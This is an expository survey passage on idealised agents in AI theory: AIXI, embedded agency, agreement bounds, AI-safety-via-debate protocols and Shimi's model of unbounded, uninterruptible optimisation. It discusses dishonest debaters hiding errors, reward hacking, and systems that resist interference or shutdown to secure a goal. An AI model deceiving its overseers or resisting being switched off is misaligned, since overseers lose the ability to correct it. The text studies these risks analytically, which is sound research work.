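Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But every policy is Pareto optimal. If a second policy differs from the first, there is a computable environment that, from the point where they first act differently, rewards the first policy's action forever and gives the second policy nothing, so the second does worse there. Leike and Hutter concluded that AIXI is a "relative theory" of intelligence.

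The machines in these proofs are contrived, and the results do not show that AIXI would behave badly with a sensible one. But "sensible" is hard to define. Markus Müller tried in 2010 to rank universal machines by how easily they simulate one another, but the ranking he wanted does not exist. We could require a machine to have short translators to and from an accepted machine, but we would still have to decide which machine to accept. Another remedy is to make the agent explore more. An agent called BayesExp does this, and in the long run its average performance approaches the best possible whatever machine it uses. But it has to take actions that it estimates are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

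Leike and Hutter note that the problem is common to Bayesian agents that learn by acting. Such an agent must either rely on its initial beliefs about what is dangerous or risk testing them. This makes their result more useful than a mere counterexample.

*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines AIXI as the best policy relative to a given prior, which makes its dependence on the prior explicit. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still uses AIXI as the upper bound on intelligence and treats its incomputability as the main difficulty. That bound holds only for a measure of intelligence that uses the same universal machine as AIXI.

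### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

Hutter wrote that AIXI assumes only that the environment comes from a computable distribution. Under this assumption, AIXI gives the true environment some weight from the start, a condition called realisability. Demski and Garrabrant explain in *Embedded Agency* (2019) how much depends on this condition.

AIXI predicts almost as well as the best program even without realisability, when no program describes the world exactly. If a hypothesis begins with a weight of 1/32, the probability that the whole mixture assigns to the data is always at least 1/32 of the probability that this hypothesis assigns to them. For this reason, Demski and Garrabrant think AIXI assumes only that all its competitors are computable, not that the world is.

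An agent's beliefs can still go badly wrong if the truth is not among the hypotheses it considers. Suppose a coin is fair, but the agent considers only two possibilities, equally likely at first: that it lands heads three quarters of the time or one quarter of the time. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of three quarters by 3, and each tail divides them by 3. Whenever heads lead by five, the odds are 243 to 1 in favour of three quarters, and whenever tails lead by five, the agent is equally sure of one quarter. Over an endless series of tosses, it will switch between these beliefs infinitely often. According to Demski and Garrabrant, such an agent may also misjudge hidden quantities or what causes what. The existing proofs that AIXI or a variant of it acts well all assume realisability, and Demski and Garrabrant say nobody knows whether it would act well without that assumption.

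Realisability already fails when one AIXI meets another, because each considers only computable opponents and AIXI isn't computable. Game theorists have a similar difficulty, which Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer described in 1993 as the need for a "grain of truth". The aim is to find a large set of strategies that also contains the best strategy for a player who is uncertain which of them the opponents are using. This is hard because each player's best strategy depends on predicting the others, who are predicting that player in turn.

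*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) presents a general solution. The solution relies on a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that MIRI researchers and others introduced in 2015. The oracle answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle, and it gives a random answer when any definite answer would lead to a contradiction. Wyeth and colleagues use it to construct a set that contains every computable strategy and also the best strategies for players with any reasonable prior over the set. If such players know the game and repeat it indefinitely, they come to play an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than a tiny amount by changing strategy alone. If they don't know the game, they can still reach one by repeatedly picking a hypothesis at random,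 in proportion to its current probability, and acting as if it were true.

The proof covers any computable game, so AIXI's trouble with other agents like itself came from a particular choice of hypotheses, which theorists could change. But the agents need the oracle, and computers can only approximate it, as they can AIXI, without knowing how close they are.

### An agent inside its world

Hutter represents the agent and the environment as two machines connected by two tapes, one carrying actions to the environment and the other carrying observations and rewards back. Each machine also has a work tape that the other cannot reach. AIXI can therefore learn that a certain action leads to zero reward forever, but none of its hypotheses describes a world in which a falling anvil destroys the computer that is choosing its actions. The argument about seizing the reward still holds, because the keyboard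 and the sensors are part of the environment.

Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the boundary with two characters. Alexei plays a video game. He sees it only through the screen, affects it only through the controller, and can hold every possible game in his head. Emmy lives inside the world that she is trying to change, as any real agent does. They divide her difficulties into four overlapping groups:

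- Decision theory. Emmy's choice is a fact about the world like any other, so it is unclear what it means to compare it with choices that she does not make.
- Embedded world-models. She is smaller than the world, so she cannot store even one complete hypothesis about it.
- Robust delegation. She can improve herself or build a successor, and has to make sure that the result keeps her goals. (Yudkowsky's proof-searching agents, who could not trust one another's proofs, are an example.)
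- Subsystem alignment. Parts of her own thinking, such as a search for ways to make money, may start to work against her other goals.

Emmy has difficulty choosing even between a 5-dollar and a 10-dollar bill when she cares only about money. Suppose an agent knows its own program, which looks for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the 5 I get x, and if I take the 10 I get y". It takes the 5 if it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, and otherwise it takes the 10. Suppose it found a proof that taking the 5 gives 5 and taking the 10 gives 0. It would then take the 5, so "I take the 10" would be false, and in logic a false statement implies anything, including that the agent gets 0. A proof of the statement would therefore make the statement true. The agent can prove this, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove the statement itself, and if it searches for long enough, it takes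 the 5.

AIXI avoids this trap because its own action is not part of the world it models. It also never has to fit its hypotheses into a limited memory. Demski and Garrabrant argue that an embedded agent faces several problems that differ in kind from AIXI's, and that it cannot solve them by approximating AIXI. They do not object to AIXI merely because nobody can run it. In Musgrave's terms, an agent's size may be negligible when we ask how to learn from evidence, but not when we ask how an agent can reason about a world larger than itself.

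They also describe AIXI as an inspiration. They feel they understand how Alexei works and want to understand Emmy equally well. Because AIXI's definition is complete, they could go through it and see which parts have no counterpart for her.

### Embedded versions of AIXI

A simple way to put AIXI into its own world is to let it predict its own actions as it predicts everything else. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study this variant, which they call joint AIXI, in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. Researchers had usually assumed it would fail, but apparently nobody had analysed it in detail.

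Wyeth and Hutter use a simple environment in which the agent outputs 0 or 1 and receives the same number as its reward. Ordinary AIXI learns this easily, since one of its hypotheses is exactly this rule. Joint AIXI, which treats its own actions as part of the world, may not learn it. For some sequences of actions, it never becomes reliably confident that the next reward will match the next action. These sequences are not computable, but AIXI's actions may not be computable either, because AIXI is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses. The truth about a world that includes those actions may therefore not be among its hypotheses.

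The result may not apply when joint AIXI chooses its own actions, because Wyeth and Hutter assume that an adversary picks them and do not know whether the agent would ever pick such a sequence itself. They also prove that a small correction, which rescales the predicted probabilities so that they add up to 1, lets the agent learn any deterministic environment, whatever the actions. It is still unknown whether something similar holds for environments that involve chance.

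In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), each hypothesis describes a whole universe that includes the agent, so the agent's actions are evidence about the rest of the world. This matters most when an agent meets a copy of itself. Suppose two copies can each cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting scores higher whatever the other copy does, so classical game theory recommends it. But an agent that expects its copy to make the same choice compares 3 points for cooperating with 1 for defecting, and cooperates.

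Meulemans and colleagues show that such reasoning follows naturally from a preference for short programs. A program for a universe with two similar agents can use the same code for both, so it is shorter than one for two unlike agents and gets more weight. They also prove that if the true universe is among the hypotheses, the agents' behaviour converges to an equilibrium in which each does nearly the best it can according to its own beliefs. Those beliefs may still be wrong about actions the agents have not tried, so the guarantee is modest. Defenders of the more orthodox causal decision theory dispute the argument for cooperating. They reply that only the effects of a choice should count, and that an agent's choice does not cause its copy's choice.

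Meulemans and colleagues describe ideal agents that can reason about themselves, which AIXI could not, but these agents are still not smaller than their world. They have unlimited computing power because they rely on reflective oracles, which make sure that the true universe is among their hypotheses. The weights they give hypotheses still depend on program length, and therefore on a reference machine, and their experience still arrives as a tidy sequence of actions and perceptions.

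Orseau and Ring removed more of AIXI's idealisations in 2012. In their most extreme model, the agent is only a string of bits in the environment's memory, and the environment can overwrite those bits at any time. Wyeth and Hutter think this model captures all the problems of embeddedness but assumes so little that it may not be a useful theory of intelligence. Demski and Garrabrant object that it measures the agent's intelligence by imagining a superintelligent designer outside the universe who decides which agent to put into it.

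Wyeth and Hutter consider AIXI with a reflective oracle an excellent approach to embeddedness that researchers may have underrated. They see its unlimited computing power as its main limitation, because this makes it unclear how the model would treat an agent that improves itself. A real agent might rewrite its program to think faster or remember more, but an agent with unlimited computing power would gain nothing from doing so.

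## Which conclusions carry over from unlimited agents to limited ones

A theorem about AIXI or any other agent with unlimited computing power is useful to engineers only if it implies something about the machines they can build. That depends on the kind of theorem.

| What holds for unlimited agents | What follows for limited agents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None of them can do a task. | None of them can do it either. | Reaching agreement with less communication than a proven minimum |
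| At least one of them can do a task. | Nothing. | Exposing any lie in a debate |
| A defence withstands every unlimited attacker. | It withstands every limited attacker. | Encryption with a random key as long as the message |
| No defence withstands an unlimited attacker. | Some defence may still withstand limited attackers. | Encryption with a short key |

As in Yudkowsky's argument for unbounded solutions, a task that is impossible for an unlimited agent is also impossible for a limited one, because the unlimited agent can run any limited agent's program. A limited agent may still fail at a task that an unlimited one can do. The same rule applies to the entries about defences, since a defence that no unlimited attacker can break is also safe from limited attackers.

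The rule holds only if the limited agent faces the same task and has no other advantage, such as extra information. A defence is useful only if a limited defender can carry it out.

### Long keys and short keys

Suppose Alice wants to send the two-bit message 01 and already shares a random two-bit key, 11, with the recipient. She adds the message and the key bit by bit, writing 0 for 1 + 1, and sends 10. An eavesdropper who intercepts 10 can try all four keys, but they give 10, 11, 00 and 01, which are all the possible messages. Because the keys were equally likely, the eavesdropper learns nothing about which message Alice sent, a property cryptographers call perfect secrecy, and a faster computer would not help her.

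Claude Shannon proved in 1949 that perfect secrecy requires a key at least as long as the message. Each key turns the intercepted text into at most one message, so if there are fewer keys than possible messages, the eavesdropper can rule out at least one message and has learned something. To send a one-gigabyte film with perfect secrecy, the sender would first have to get a gigabyte of random key to the recipient safely, and could use it only once.

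In practice, people encrypt films and bank transfers with keys of 256 bits. An unlimited eavesdropper could try every key and keep the one that produces a readable message. But there are 2²⁵⁶, or about 1.2 × 10⁷⁷, keys, and a computer that tested 10¹⁸ of them a second would need

2²⁵⁶/10¹⁸ ≈ 1.2 × 10⁵⁹ seconds ≈ 3.7 × 10⁵¹ years

to try them all, and half as long on average. Anyone who took Shannon's theorem as advice against short keys would be giving up a defence that works. The same caution applies to arguments that no safeguard could hold back an AI system with an unlimited ability to optimise.

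This calculation does not prove that short keys are safe, because an eavesdropper might find a shortcut that avoids the search. Cryptographers trust the common methods because many people have tried and failed to break them, which is good evidence but not a proof of the kind that exists for the one-time key.

### How much unlimited agents must communicate to agree

An impossibility result for unlimited agents would apply to every future AI system, however capable. Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, looked for such a result about the cost of reaching agreement. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, treats alignment as a conversation in which people and AI systems compare what they expect. The model works like this:

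- There are M tasks. Each has up to D possible states, one of which is the real one, and an objective f that gives every state a score between 0 and 1.
- There are N agents. Each starts with its own prior over the states and its own partial information about which state is real.
- The agents take turns to announce something, such as the score they currently expect. The others rule out every state in which the speaker would have announced something different, and update their beliefs.
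- The agents have agreed when, for every task and every pair of agents i and k,

Pr(|Eᵢ[f] − Eₖ[f]| ≤ ε) > 1 − δ

Here Eᵢ[f] is the score that agent i expects, ε is the largest gap that counts as agreement, and δ limits the chance of a larger gap. If ε is 0.05, agents who expect scores of 0.62 and 0.65 agree.

Unlimited agents are perfectly rational, cooperate fully and can compute anything instantly. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that such agents must agree if they start from the same prior. In 2005 Scott Aaronson showed that two of them need only about 1/(δε²) messages to agree approximately, however many states there are. Nayebi drops the assumption of a shared prior because an AI system will not start with the same beliefs as everyone it works with. He uses ν for the distance between the agents' priors.

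Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, gives several bounds on the communication that agreement requires. Leaving out constant factors, the main ones are:

| Method of communicating | Bound |
|---|---|
| Any method | At least MN² log(1/ε) bits in the worst case |
| Methods that first establish a shared prior in a certain way, using messages in which each bit is only limited evidence | At least MN²(Dν + log(1/ε)) bits in the worst case |
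| Nayebi's own procedure | At most MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²) messages |

For two agents, five tasks and an ε of 0.01, the first bound is about 130 bits, less than a short text message. It becomes impractically large only when there are very many objectives or agents. If 50 yes-or-no features describe a situation and every combination has its own objective, M is 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, and the bound rises to 3 × 10¹⁶ bits. Nayebi concludes that nobody can feasibly encode all human values in an AI system, and that developers should agree on a small set of objectives instead.

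Assuming unlimited computing power, perfect rationality, full cooperation and clear messages does not weaken this conclusion, because these assumptions only make agreement easier. But some of Nayebi's other assumptions make agreement harder, and the bounds may not apply to real agents for whom those assumptions are false.

One of these is that the tasks are the worst possible. Nayebi proves that some objectives and priors require this much communication, but not that human values are among them. If a million objectives are unrelated, the agents have to discuss each one. Human values are probably more closely related. For example, someone who knows what a colleague thinks about lying to customers can guess what she thinks about lying to suppliers. A system trained on human writing may also start with beliefs fairly close to ours, and the term Dν shrinks as the priors get closer. Nayebi's advice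 to compress objectives and exploit what is known about a task depends on this kind of structure.

People may also need less agreement than this. Suppose a surgeon thinks an operation has a 90 per cent chance of success and the patient thinks 70 per cent. With an ε of 0.05 they disagree, but if both consider anything above 50 per cent good enough, they will make the same choice. Nayebi acknowledges that full agreement is not always necessary, because f can simply record whether an action is the best one, and the agents then only have to agree about that. However, the general bound guarantees only that some objectives are hard to agree on, and these may not include objectives of this simpler type. People also leave decisions to specialists without comparing beliefs in detail.

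The bounds are therefore a good reason not to specify a huge number of unrelated objectives one at a time, but they do not show that any particular list of human values is too long.

Nayebi also studied limited agents, who estimate by repeated sampling what unlimited agents would say. In one of his examples, two agents share a prior and have one task, with ε and δ both equal to 1/2. Aaronson's formula gives 8 messages for unlimited agents, apart from a constant factor. For limited agents who have to pass for ideal reasoners by a modest standard, Nayebi's formula gives about 10 to the power of 10¹³ basic operations, far more than the number of atoms in the universe. The task is easy for unlimited agents but may be hopeless for limited ones, though this figure is an upper bound on how long his procedure takes, and a better procedure might be much faster.

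Nayebi also gives a lower bound for limited agents that use this kind of sampling. If two agents' priors differ by only e^(−D), where D is the number of states, the agents may need about e^D samples before they can start talking. With 100 states, that is about 3 × 10⁴³ samples. He infers that reward hacking is inevitable when there are many states, because any feasible number of samples will miss some rare and harmful states.

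Sampling will plausibly miss rare states, but this example overstates the consequences. Two priors that differ so little give almost the same expected score for any objective between 0 and 1, so agents with the same information would already agree for any reasonable ε. The difference matters only if the rare state would be harmful enough to outweigh its low probability. This supports Nayebi's more modest recommendation to concentrate testing on the situations where a failure would be most dangerous.

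### Debate between perfect debaters

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a way to supervise AI systems whose work is too complicated for people to check. It suggests training two systems to argue in front of a human judge. Each answers a question, they take turns making short statements, and the judge picks the winner. In one example, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge does not need to know every argument about holidays, because each debater will look for the weakest point in the other's case.

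A debate can settle a question that the judge could not answer alone. Suppose, for example, that Alice claims there are seven primes up to 16, when there are six.

1. Alice has to divide her total between the two halves of the range. She claims four primes from 1 to 8, which is right, and three from 9 to 16. Bob challenges the second half.
2. She claims one prime from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16. Bob challenges the numbers from 13 to 16.
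3. She claims one prime in 13 and 14 and one in 15 and 16. Bob challenges the last pair.
4. She has to say which of them is prime, and picks 15. The judge divides 15 by 3, and Alice loses.

Each round halves the range, so a debate over numbers up to 2²⁵⁶ would take only 256 rounds. Irving and colleagues proved a more general result about judges that are polynomial-time algorithms. The running time of such an algorithm grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. If both debaters play perfectly, a judge of this kind can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. These include questions about perfect play in many board games.

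Later work suggests that the judge may need to read very little of the debate. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) proved in *Debate is efficient with your time* that if a circuit with s components can compute the answer, a judge needs to read at most log(s) + 3 bits of the debate. For a billion components, that is about 33 bits.

The debaters have a much harder job. To choose the right half of the range to challenge, Bob has to know how many primes it contains. The best method that Irving and colleagues cite takes about 2^(n/2) steps to count the primes up to 2ⁿ. When n is 256, this is more than 10³⁸ steps, which would take about ten trillion years at 10¹⁸ steps a second. The theorem assumes that debaters do such calculations instantly, so it implies nothing about limited debaters.

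Irving and colleagues called their complexity results analogies and wrote that no practical system could play the debate game perfectly. They hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie, and said that only experiments could settle whether it was.

### Lies that neither side can locate

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates between people. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find. They called this the problem of obfuscated arguments and had no solution to it.

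Suppose, for example, that x is the product of two secret primes, each 300 digits long, and that Alice claims x is prime. Bob can quickly find out that she is wrong, because fast tests reveal whether a number is prime without finding its factors. Alice then divides the numbers between 1 and x into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor of x. At least one of these claims is false, but to know which, Bob would have to locate a factor. RSA encryption relies on the fact that nobody knows an efficient way to do this on an ordinary computer, so Bob has no known practical way to identify a false claim.

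Alice doesn't know the factors either. Both debaters know that her argument contains an error, but neither can find it. If Bob guesses, he has about one chance in ten of picking a bad range in each round, so he has about one chance in a million of picking a bad range in all six rounds.

Barnes and Christiano's finding is compatible with the 2018 theorem, since an unlimited Bob would factor x. But it counts against the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie when both debaters have the same limited ability, because limiting both sides equally can help one more than the other.

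### Doubly efficient debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removes the assumption that the honest debater has unlimited computing power. In its protocols, the honest debater needs only polynomial time to win reliably, even against a dishonest debater with unlimited computing power. Only the dishonest debater is unlimited, so the guarantee covers every dishonest system that anyone could build, which makes it as useful as the guarantee of the one-time key.

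In the simplest version, both debaters follow the same written instructions for working out an answer, and some steps call for a human judgement. An honest debater can carry out every step, so it can find a step where its opponent went wrong. A person then judges only that step. The number of human judgements stays constant however long the calculation is, so a person might check a whole legal contract by reading a few of its sentences.

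This would stop Alice's trick with the primes. She would have to write out her whole argument in steps that a person could check, and checking every candidate factor of a 600-digit number would take around 10³⁰⁰ steps. But honest debaters would also have to write out complete arguments. A system that submits software would have to explain every part so thoroughly that the explanation already answered any objection. The protocol therefore assumes that a complete argument exists and is short enough to produce. Polynomial running times can also be impractically long, since n¹⁰⁰ is polynomial but means 10¹⁰⁰ steps when n is 10.

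### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) presents a protocol in which the honest debater no longer has to find the error. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, states how likely each one is to be true. Alice picks a subclaim for the next round and says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high or too low. She then divides that subclaim, and earns a reward if Bob's new estimates show that the old one was wrong in the direction she named. In the last round, human judgement replaces Bob's estimates.

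Suppose Alice makes 100 subclaims, exactly one is false, and nobody can tell which. Bob can give each subclaim a 99 per cent chance of being true and still be certain that Alice's overall claim is wrong. Whichever subclaim Alice picks, it is probably true, in which case Bob's estimate is off by only one percentage point. She can gain very little from so small an error, so hiding a false subclaim is no longer worthwhile.

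But Bob could use the same answer against an honest argument with 100 essential steps, so the protocol works only for stable arguments. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each subclaim has at most a chance ε of getting the wrong answer, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. A proof in which all 100 steps must be right has a ρ of 100. If two thirds of the studies of a drug found it effective, the claim that most did has a ρ of 4, because a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn it. Over three rounds, the number of debates training needs before it gives a useful signal is proportional to ρ³, which is 64 for the argument about the drug and a million for the proof.

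If an honest Alice has a stable argument and can answer every question it raises, she is therefore guaranteed a positive expected reward, however powerful Bob is. If every argument she can find is unstable, she loses even when she is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this an error on the safe side, and suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in a form a computer can check.

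Bob's guarantee is weaker. It holds on average over many questions, not for each one. The ratio of the operations he may need to those Alice needs also includes a factor of q × 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in a round. This factor is about 10¹⁰ for ten subclaims, so his effort is comparable to Alice's only when q is small.

A more serious problem is that Bob's strategy depends on Alice's, and the proof gives no practical way to find it. The proof constructs Bob by correcting his estimates step by step until Alice cannot tell them from the truth. Each correction requires the true answers, which would take exponential computing power to obtain. The proof shows that a suitable limited Bob exists, but only an unlimited designer could build him this way. Ordinary training might find him another way, which experiments could test.

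The main theorem in the first version of the paper also contained a mistake, because the paper defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the mistake and replaced the definition, and a corrected version appeared in July 2026.

### Objecting to fragile arguments

The same three researchers and Brown-Cohen have since devised a protocol that handles the same class of problems without requiring Bob to have a strategy tailored to Alice. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which Alice again divides up her claim. Bob can then either win by showing that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, or pick a subclaim at random and continue.

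Suppose Alice claims that two thirds of the papers on a subject support her, and that a majority would be enough. If the majority is actually against her, she is wrong about at least a sixth of all the papers. Bob picks at random from the two thirds she counts as support, so he has at least a (1/6)/(2/3), or 1/4, chance of finding a false subclaim. After three rounds of such arguments, he has at least one chance in 64 of reaching an error that a person can see, and over 300 debates he would expose Alice with a probability of about 99 per cent. If she claims only 50 papers out of 99, a single false one could change the result. Bob might have to check all 50 to find it, so he objects that the argument is too fragile.

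With this protocol, honesty is each side's best strategy on every question, whatever the other side does. Bob can work out his probabilities from the form of the argument, without access to the true answers. But Alice still needs a stable argument, and nobody knows how many important questions have one.

All these protocols also assume that people answer the simple questions at the end of a debate correctly. Irving and colleagues worried early on that judges might favour what they already believed. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) lists three things that a case for the safety of debate would still need, among others: good human input, a solution to obfuscated arguments, and guarantees that training explores enough strategies.

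Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better than theirs if it treats human judgement as a black box, using people's answers without assuming anything about how they reach them. If the most stable argument for a claim has d rounds with a stability of ρ in each, finding an error takes at least on the order of ρᵈ queries. This limit is on queries, not computing time, so faster debaters would not get around it. To do so, a protocol would have to use some knowledge of how people judge.

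## Unbounded, uninterruptible optimisation as a model of AI risk

Adam Shimi's model of AI risk, proposed in July 2022, puts no limit on how far a system can change the world, whereas Shannon's perfect chess player and AIXI have no limit on how much they can compute. *Abstracting The Hardness of Alignment*, the Conjecture essay that introduced the model, treats alignment as the problem of dealing with "unbounded atomic optimization". Shimi had noticed that alignment researchers tell very different stories about how AI could cause a catastrophe but seem to worry about the same thing, and he wanted a model of what the stories have in common. He expected the model to be wrong in some way, as any model is, and called it a productive mistake.

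### The three parts of the model

Shimi uses "optimisation" to mean pushing the world towards a given set of states. A farmer who drains a marsh to grow wheat is optimising, but a computer that only searches for the shortest route between two towns is not. Shimi admits he has no exact measure of optimisation, but he lists what increases it. The farmer needs more if the marsh is deep, if she wants wheat on one particular field, if she specifies the result in finer detail, or if the harvest has to be certain or come every year.

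"Unbounded" optimisation is finite but has no known limit. All the optimisation we are used to has obvious limits. Even absolute monarchs died, and none has imposed their will for thousands of years. People can manipulate one another, but only up to a point. Shimi argues that if a system could put any amount of effort into persuasion, we could not count on any belief to withstand it.

In computer science, an atomic operation is one that no other process can observe half finished. A bank transfer should be atomic, so that nobody sees money that has left one account but not yet reached the other. Shimi borrows the term for optimisation that nobody can interrupt in practice. Stopping it may be physically possible, but only with enormous resources or by solving another very hard problem, such as getting all the world's governments to agree.

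### What the stories have in common

The best-known story is fast self-improvement, which alignment researchers call FOOM. An AI system improves itself, uses its new abilities to improve itself further, and soon acts too quickly and cleverly for anyone to stop it. Paul Christiano, Evan Hubinger and Andrew Critch have described more gradual scenarios. In Critch's version, the optimisation comes from the economy as a whole. People could switch off any single machine, but they would have to coordinate worldwide to stop the process.

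Shimi gives three reasons why optimisation might become harder to interrupt:

- Computers work faster than people, so human supervision slows an automated process down. Companies may remove it once the process seems to work well.
- Companies can build impressive systems without understanding them. Competition rewards them for selling such systems instead of spending years on working out what the systems do.
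- Stopping may require an agreement that everyone has a reason to break. A company that carries on while its rivals pause gets most of the benefit.

Shimi also uses the model to explain how aligning AI differs from aligning a society through laws, a company through incentives or a species through breeding. Those processes may have no obvious limit either, but they are slow enough for people to notice problems and correct them, as cathedral builders could repair cracks that spread over decades.

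### A modest goal

Suppose someone asks a powerful AI system to make sure that the United States produces 20 billion paperclips a year, which Shimi puts at about twice the current number. This is a proxy for what the person really wants, presumably more paperclips in a world otherwise much like ours. Shimi names three conditions that make even such a modest goal dangerous:

- The target is loose, so it includes many outcomes that the person would hate.
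- The system has to reach the target with high probability.
- Once the system has reached the target, it has to keep the world there.

A few new factories would be enough to reach the target, but the system can use further effort to make success more certain. Suppose that one factory can produce all the paperclips and that each factory fails with a probability of 0.1, independently of the others. With k factories,

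P(success) = 1 − 0.1ᵏ

The probability is 0.9 for one factory, 0.99 for two and 0.999 for three. It never reaches 1, so a system whose only goal is to raise it always has a reason to build another factory. Wars, strikes, changes in the law and people who want to switch the system off could also stop production. Shimi suggests that the safest world for paperclips might be one where the system has rebuilt the Earth to make them and people can no longer interfere. This is an example of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals can have reasons to acquire the same means, such as resources and protection from interference.

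*Chaining the evil genie*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that limiting the goal removes the danger, because a system that has a factory and only has to build one paperclip would gain nothing from subjugating humanity. But limiting the number of paperclips doesn't limit how certain the system tries to be of getting them. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, a plan's expected value is its probability of success, which the system can raise indefinitely.

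The objection works better if effort counts against a plan. Suppose that building each factory subtracts 0.001 on the same scale. The third factory adds 0.009 to the probability of success and is worth building, but the fourth adds only 0.0009 and is not. *Chaining the evil genie* similarly assumes that the system will make paperclips the ordinary way as long as that is easier. Shimi's argument leaves out both the penalty for effort and the risk that a drastic plan will fail. A system that is not sure it can defeat its opponents may have a better chance of making its paperclips if it does not provoke them.

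Shimi states the conditions so that people can see where to intervene in the argument or in the system. Designers can look for a proxy with better properties. Critics can ask whether realistic goals have all three properties, or whether the incentive to do harm is as strong as he supposes, given the resources it would take and the risk of failure. Researchers can also specify how a particular system would work and check whether the argument still holds, or drop a condition and check whether the danger remains.

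### Maximising a utility function

Shimi also considers a system that maximises a utility function U, which assigns a number to every possible state of the world. He thinks that two conditions are needed for a catastrophe. One is that the states people had in mind when they chose U have far less than the maximum utility. Someone who asks for as much money as possible is probably thinking of millions, and not of the largest number that a computer made from all the matter in the universe could store. The other is that there is a physically reachable level of utility, u, above which everything is terrible:

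if U(s) ≥ u, then the state s is terrible

A system that gets stronger without limit and that nobody can stop will eventually reach u. Until then it may be harmless or even useful.

The second condition implies that any state people want has less than the maximum utility, because such a state is not terrible and so its utility must be lower than u. The first condition adds only that the difference is large. Shimi called the two conditions his best guess, and stating them separately makes that guess easy to check.

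The second condition is also demanding, because *every* state above the threshold has to be terrible. This is plausible if U counts paperclips, since close to the maximum almost all the available matter would be paperclips, leaving almost none for people. It is false for a function that gives enough weight to people's welfare. A designer could also make U level off at 20 billion paperclips. Some pleasant states would then have the maximum utility, and neither condition would hold. But this is again a modest goal, and the system could still do harm to make success more certain.

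### Generality and probability

Shimi calls his model an abstraction. This is partly right, because the model leaves out what kind of AI does the optimising, and leaving this out doesn't misdescribe any AI system. But the model also assumes that nobody can interrupt the optimisation, which may well be false of the systems that people build. If so, that assumption is an idealisation. Shimi concedes that his own views have influenced the model, and that its main distortion is to assume that alignment is hard.

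He also claims that the scenario is more probable because it is general. Almost any story about AI risk, he says, still works if one replaces its particular mechanism with unbounded, uninterruptible optimisation. The general scenario is therefore at least as probable as each particular story, and every new story can only strengthen the case for it.

As a matter of probability, this is correct. If A, B and C are three ways in which such optimisation could arise, then

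P(A or B or C) ≥ the largest of P(A), P(B) and P(C)

Critch's story is a good answer to someone who dismisses AI risk only because fast self-improvement seems far-fetched. Shimi reports that such people often accept the risk when he tells them this story instead.

However, a story that cannot happen adds nothing, so someone still has to show that each one is possible. Suppose that three stories have probabilities of 5, 3 and 2 per cent. If they are independent, the probability that at least one comes true is 1 − 0.95 × 0.97 × 0.98, or 9.7 per cent. But they may all rest on the same assumption, for instance that some future system will have practically unlimited power over the world. Suppose that this has a probability of 10 per cent and that, if it is true, the stories have independent probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent. Each story is exactly as probable as before, but now

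P(A or B or C) = 0.1 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.072

If every scenario depends on the same assumption, and that assumption has a 10 per cent chance of being true, then adding another hundred scenarios cannot raise the probability that at least one occurs above 10 per cent. Critics who doubt the assumption can therefore reasonably be unmoved by more scenarios.

Shimi's claim is also more about the mechanism than the catastrophe. He writes that we are in trouble whenever we have unbounded, uninterruptible optimisation, however it comes about. He then says that such optimisation is not enough, because most scenarios also need conditions on how people apply it, such as a loose target. The probability of a catastrophe depends on those conditions too, and adding new mechanisms does not make those conditions more likely.

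The meaning of "unbounded" shifts in a similar way. By Shimi's definition, there is a limit but we don't know it. Yet he also says that no amount of buttresses will hold up "the cathedral of our ideals". Builders who don't know how hard the wind can blow have a good reason to build strongly, but they cannot conclude that the cathedral will fall. A safeguard that would fail against unlimited optimisation may still hold against any system that people build, just as short encryption keys do against real eavesdroppers.

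### Gradual progress

The most common objection to the model is that AI may improve gradually enough for people to correct problems as they arise. No single system would then have to be perfectly safe. Developers could release an imperfect one, see how it fails and fix the fault in the next version, as they already do with chatbots. People could therefore interrupt the optimisation between versions, which the model assumes they cannot do.

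Shimi thought this looked more like wishful thinking than an argument. Nearly two months earlier, in *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment* (2022), he had written that assuming a limit on an AI system's abilities only because it makes the problem easier "is not an argument, just a wish". He noted that engineers usually know roughly what forces a bridge will have to bear, and argued that someone who wants to assume a limit on an AI system should either find evidence for one or enforce one.

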